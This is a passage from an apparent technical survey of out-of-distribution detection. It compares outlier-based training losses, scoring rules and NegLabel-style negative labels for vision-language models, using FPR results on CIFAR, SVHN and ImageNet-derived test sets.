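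Better estimates of p(i|x) account for nearly all the improvement. When Bitterwolf and colleagues combined class probabilities from the plain classifier with p(i|x) from the shared network, the mean FPR was 15.96% on CIFAR-10 and 33.38% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as when both estimates came from the shared network. A network that must also recognise classes probably learns features that describe objects, while one that only has to separate two photograph collections can rely on superficial differences between them.

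In their conference slides, Bitterwolf and colleagues state that shared training benefits both tasks. The evidence for classification is weak. Accuracy rose from 95.16% to 95.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.16% to 77.35% on CIFAR-100, but the shared network averaged 95.21% and 77.11% over five runs. The classifier's own confidence became a better detector on CIFAR-10, where its mean FPR fell from 53.0% to 29.3%, even though the classifier's loss never uses outliers. Its detection performance hardly changed on CIFAR-100.

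The shared network can also learn from ID images without class labels, which the other two losses cannot use directly. In one experiment, only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had labels. Outlier Exposure, trained on those images alone, had an accuracy of 72.5% and a mean FPR of 86.4%. The shared network, which also used the unlabelled images, had an accuracy of 86.7% and a mean FPR of 29.7% (with s₂). Part of this gap comes from training on ten times as many ID images. Two methods whose optimal outputs carry much the same information can therefore perform very differently when labels are scarce.

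### What the outliers make the network learn

With OpenImages as the outliers, p(i|x) is the probability that a small image came from CIFAR rather than from a shrunken OpenImages photograph. A network can estimate this without recognising the object, and the results suggest that the networks largely did so. With s₁, the background-class network accepted only five of 10,000 unseen OpenImages photographs (0.05%). OpenImages is a general collection, so far more than five of those photographs must show a car, a dog, a bird or another CIFAR-10 class. No source gives their number, but the network must have rejected most of them, although they are ID under the no-known-object rule.

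The same reasoning explains the 72.0% on CIFAR-100. Its images come from the same source as CIFAR-10's and have the same look, so a network that has learned to recognise that look gives them a high p(i|x). Bitterwolf and colleagues saw an extreme form of this when the ID images and the outliers had been shrunk with different interpolation methods. The network used the differences left by the resizing to separate the two sets perfectly in training, but it did not generalise to other test sets.

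With 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers, the shortcut is mostly gone, because the outliers and CIFAR come from the same source. The background-class network's FPR on CIFAR-100 fell from 72.0% to 24.8% with s₁ and from 55.2% to 24.1% with s₂, so the choice of score hardly matters with these outliers. The comparison is not fully controlled, since these networks also trained without one kind of image distortion used in the OpenImages runs. The outliers probably also include objects from CIFAR-100's classes, which makes CIFAR-100 less of an unseen test. Even so, switching the outliers reduced the FPR on CIFAR-100 more than any change of loss or score did.

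Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried a deliberately narrow set of outliers, the house numbers in SVHN. These results use CIFAR-10 as the ID data:

| Network | Score | Uniform noise | CIFAR-100 | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | top class probability | 75.7 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Background class | s₁ | 100.0 | 55.2 | 54.3 |
| Shared network | s₁ | 100.0 | 77.0 | 73.0 |
| Background class | s₂ | 98.5 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
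| Shared network | s₂ | 0.0 | 60.8 | 46.3 |
| Outlier Exposure | s₃ | 92.0 | 60.6 | 63.7 |

(The paper prints the plain classifier's row in the column order of another table, which gives a mean of 64.6%. The row above uses the right order.) The networks with s₁ learned their task perfectly, rejecting every unseen house number, but they accepted all of the uniform noise. The methods also no longer perform similarly. The shared network with s₃ has a mean FPR of 46.3%, compared with 63.7% for Outlier Exposure, even though their optimal scores are the same. Uniform noise accounts for about three quarters of that gap.

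When the unfamiliar images are unknown in advance, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s₂ with a background class or a shared network as the safest option. The SVHN results support this for the shared network, but with the background class, s₁ had the lower mean.

Density models are the extreme case, since the matching binary classifier uses uniform noise as its outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the generative model PixelCNN++ and a binary classifier trained against noise both separate ID images from noise with an AUROC of 100%. But on SVHN, PixelCNN++ has an AUROC of 7.1% and the classifier 71.2%, while on LSUN classrooms they have 89.0% and 34.7%. Their optimal scores are equivalent, but the trained models rank these images in nearly opposite ways. As argued in the previous section, neither kind of training gives the model information about such photographs.

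Real outlier collections also tend to contain quite a few ID images, which take elaborate algorithms or a lot of human work to remove, as Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) warn in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Instead of collecting outliers, they make them by altering the ID images, which they rotate, blur, add noise to, cut pieces out of, rearrange, or reduce to edges. But a rotated dog is still a dog, as they acknowledge, so many of these outliers show known classes by design. The in-distribution probability then measures whether an image looks unaltered.

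This training can still help. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ten passes of it reduced the FPR on CIFAR-100 to 32.6%, compared with 53.1% for maximum softmax probability on the original network. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, however, the FPR on CIFAR-10 rose from 58.9% to 69.9%.

Wu and colleagues' experiments also provide a further test of the equivalence, because they train with two losses on the same kind of outliers. One is the energy loss with margins, whose optimal score is equivalent to s₁. The other compares pairs. Let S be the negative energy, x an ID image, x′ an outlier, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β a fixed positive number. The loss for the pair is

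$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{S(x)-S(x')}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the loss of a classifier that sees two images, one ID and one outlier, and has to say which is which. Its best estimate of the probability that x is the ID image is r(x)/(r(x) + r(x′)), where r is the density ratio. Setting σ equal to this gives

$$S^*(x) = \beta \log r(x) + \text{constant}$$

This score increases with r(x), so it is also equivalent to s₁, and the two losses therefore have equivalent optima. Their results agree on CIFAR-10, with mean FPRs of 15.6% for the margin loss and 15.3% for the pair loss. They differ on CIFAR-100, where the mean FPR was 49.8% with the margin loss and 39.3% with the pair loss, and on SVHN the FPRs were 36.2% and 8.0%. Wu and colleagues prefer the pair loss because the difference cancels an unknown normalising constant in the energy. Since both optima rank images the same way, the gap must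 come from how close training got to them, including the choice of margins and weights, and from how the networks generalised.

A fair comparison of losses therefore needs the same outliers and training schedule for every method. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare their method with four earlier ones, including Outlier Exposure and energy training, in this way, fine-tuning a trained classifier with the same 300,000 outliers each time. Their method adds a penalty to Outlier Exposure when confidence on ID images does not exceed confidence on outliers by a large enough margin. They report significant improvements over the earlier methods.

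However, their outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which favours CIFAR networks for the reason above. Their test sets are textures, scenes, house numbers and other images unlike CIFAR, so the comparison leaves out the near-OOD case, where the choice between s₁ and s₃ mattered most in 2022.

### Words as outliers

Vision-language models make it possible to describe outliers in words instead of collecting images of them. These models learn from images and their captions to place both in a shared space, where an image lies close to text that describes it. To use one as a classifier, a developer compares an image with the names of the known classes. NegLabel, a detector published in 2024, adds negative labels, which are words for things outside the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues give its score as

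$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)+\sum_{m} a(x,\hat t_m)}, \qquad a(x,t) = e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01}$$

The t_c are the known class names, the t̂_m are the negative labels, and cos(x, t) is the cosine similarity between image x and text t. An image with similarity 0.30 to one known name and 0.32 to one negative label, and no other close matches, scores e³⁰/(e³⁰ + e³²), or about 0.12.

The formula has the same form as p(i|x), with the known names in place of p(x|i)p(i) and the negative labels in place of p(x|o)p(o). A background-class network also gives this formula under s₁ when the outliers are split into many classes. This comparison is only of form. NegLabel trains no network on outliers, so no theorem shows that its score equals the probability that an image came from one distribution or another. We can still use the comparison to predict that listing every negative label twice,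 which doubles the second sum for all images, would act like doubling λ and leave their order unchanged. The order depends on which words are on the list.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this on Fi-ImageNet-1K, the 655 validation images that show objects outside the known classes. They used eight vision-language models and kept the known names fixed while changing the negative labels:

| Negative labels | Number | Mean FPR |
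|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 0 | 77.8% |
| WordNet words far from the known names | 5,000 | 74.6% |
| Outlier categories from a language model (EOE) | 500 | 70.2% |
| Near siblings of each class from a language model | about 19,600 | 58.6% |
| Near siblings and WordNet words | about 24,600 | 58.8% |
| True names of the 655 objects | 522 | 13.8% |

NegLabel selects the WordNet words least similar to the names of the known classes. These words are a poor choice for detecting images that people had mistaken for a known class, much as house numbers were a poor choice of outliers for detecting CIFAR-100 images. With NegLabel's words, two of the eight models did worse than with the best score that uses no negatives.

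The near siblings come from asking a language model for 20 similar things for each known class. They beat the WordNet words on every model, by 6.8 to 22.2 points. Adding the WordNet words to them gave no gain on average, although the combined list beat either list alone on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, where the unknown objects are more varied. EOE also adds a penalty to the score, so its row does not isolate the effect of the words.

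When the negative labels are the true names of the unfamiliar objects, they match the test images exactly, as when training and test outliers come from the same distribution. Such a detector can't be used in practice, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar objects will appear. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models' features are good enough and that the missing vocabulary limits detection.

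That fits the five models with an FPR below 10%. It fits less well for the smallest model, CLIP-B/16, which still accepts 33.6% of the images with the true names. The test set may also make the models look better than they are. Annotators kept only images whose object they could name, using a description by GPT-5.4 as part of their evidence, so objects that such models cannot name are probably underrepresented.

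Generated siblings cannot cover everything either. In 297 of the 655 images, the object is not a close relative of the class in the original label. For example, a list of fish similar to an electric ray is unlikely to include the Denison barb that was labelled "electric ray". The siblings of some other known fish might include it, but the score falls only if the list contains the right word or one close to it. The best model with siblings alone, SigLIP2-g, had an FPR of 51.3%, compared with 6.0% with the true names.
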